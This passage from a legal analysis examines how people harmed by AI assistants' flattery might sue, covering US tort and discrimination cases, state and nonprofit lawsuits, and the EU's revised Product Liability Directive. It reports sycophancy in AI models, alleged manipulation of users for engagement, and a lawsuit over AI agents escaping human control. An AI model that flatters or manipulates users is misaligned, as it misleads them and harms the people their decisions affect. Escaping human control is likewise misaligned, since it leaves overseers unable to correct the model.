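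In older cases, courts distinguished between tools and ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents weren't a product. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to do what it was designed to do.

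The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the chatbot case, made a similar distinction, treating the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The case settled before the court reached the merits, and Mondaq describes the question as still open.

Flattery is hard to place on either side of that line. The employee would argue that a tendency to agree with users is a design feature, since a paired test can measure it across many subjects. The developer would reply that the employee is objecting to an opinion that dismissal was reasonable. Even if the employee won this argument, product liability normally excludes pure economic loss. The AI LEAD Act would remove both obstacles in the US, but it hasn't passed. For now, a patient with a physical injury has much more to gain than the employee from calling an assistant a product.

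### *Mobley v. Workday*

Anti-discrimination law offers a way around several of these obstacles. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, and employers rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability.

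In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, allowed the main claims to continue. The discrimination statutes count an employer's agents as employers, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday. Lin stressed that the software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than just applying the employers' criteria. In her view, it made no difference that software did this work instead of a person.

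In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim against Workday. The company had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated, which it denies.

Mobley didn't need to establish a common-law duty of care, and pure economic loss wasn't an obstacle because the statutes exist partly to protect people's jobs. He also didn't have to be a Workday customer. The employee in the dismissal example could try the same argument against the assistant's developer, but would face two difficulties.

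First, the employer delegated nothing to the assistant, because one manager asked it a question and kept control of the decision. As with the *SCHUFA* judgment, the employee would have a stronger case if a human resources department routinely followed an assistant's recommendations. Second, the statutes prohibit discrimination but not bad judgement.

### Harm spread across many people

Courts and legislatures sometimes relax the usual rules when a product harms many people slightly, or harms a few people who can't tell that they were harmed. Four such remedies could apply to AI flattery, though each solves only part of the problem.

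**Market-share liability** comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed tumours because her mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, but she couldn't tell which of about 200 companies had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

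This could help an employee who knows that the manager used an assistant but not which one. It wouldn't help the employee prove that flattery caused the dismissal, whereas Sindell's claim assumed that some company's DES had caused her illness. DES was also the same drug whoever made it, while AI models differ greatly in how far they defer to users, so dividing the cost by market share would make developers of candid models pay for harm caused by flattering ones.

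**Loss of chance** deals with causation directly. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had reduced a cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, but the Washington Supreme Court let his family sue over the lost chance. Many American states now accept such claims against doctors, though few courts have extended them beyond medicine. The House of Lords rejected a similar claim in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), where the patient's chance had fallen from 42% to 25%.

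English law is more generous to claimants when the loss is financial. Under *Allied Maples v. Simmons & Simmons* (1995), if a loss depends on what a third party would have done, the claimant has to prove only a real chance of a better outcome, and receives damages in proportion to that chance. Lord Lowry applied the same idea in *Spring*, where the claimant had to prove only that the careless reference had deprived him of a reasonable chance of being hired by Scottish Amicable. If an English court recognised a duty to the dismissed employee, uncertainty about the manager's decision might therefore reduce the damages without defeating the claim.

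Class actions spread the cost of a lawsuit over many claimants. Whether a model tends to side with its user is the same question for every claimant, so a class action would suit that part of the employee's case, but the rest varies from person to person. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the US Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women who alleged discrimination in pay and promotion, because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion and nothing connected them. Lawyers for dismissed employees could argue that a shared assistant connects the managers' decisions, but each manager would have given it a different account. They would also have to find employees who don't know that they belong to the class.

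Public enforcement does not depend on finding individual victims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for allegedly making false claims about safety. The attorneys general cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement. The harms they list include violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, but they focus on users, particularly children. Even so, a court order that made ChatGPT less flattering to its users would also protect the people whom those users make decisions about.

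Private organisations can sometimes seek such orders too. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX for an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, mostly over AI agents escaping human control (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). Under a 2023 California Supreme Court ruling, an organisation may be able to sue under this law if it had to divert its own staff and money to respond to an unfair practice. A tenants' union or workers' group could try this over flattery without finding anyone who lost a home or a job because of it.

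Public enforcement and injunctions are better suited to preventing flattery than to compensating the people it harms. Private claimants under the Unfair Competition Law can't win damages, and the penalties a state collects usually don't go to people in the employee's position.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive removes any doubt that software counts as a product. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

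Any individual who suffers one of the listed kinds of damage can claim, whether or not they bought or used the product. They don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they do have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
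- A court can presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.
- A developer's liability doesn't shrink because somebody else's mistake contributed to the damage.

The last rule matters most for a patient whose doctor trusted a flattering assistant. If a defect in the assistant caused the patient's injury, the developer couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the doctor.

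The patient would still have to show that the fault lay in the assistant's software and not just in the information it gave, because under the directive's preamble information isn't a product. In an earlier case, *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's software generates its advice, which is a good reason to treat it differently, but the Court hasn't yet ruled on this.

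For the employee and the tenant, the main obstacle is the list of damage covered. Besides the kinds mentioned earlier, it includes medically recognised psychological harm but leaves out damage to property used only for work and the loss of data used for professional purposes. The preamble states that pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination aren't enough by themselves. An employee therefore can't recover earnings lost through a dismissal, although a patient could recover the same earnings if an injury kept them from working. An employee who developed a diagnosed depression might have a claim for that illness, but would have to show that the assistant caused it.

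In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove causation in negligence claims. Employees and tenants must therefore rely on national law, which varies. Germany's general negligence rule mostly excludes pure economic loss. France's Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, with no separate duty of care and no general exclusion for financial loss. An employee dismissed in France could therefore avoid the problem that *Ultramares* creates in New York, but would still have to prove that the developer was at fault and that the flattery caused their dismissal.
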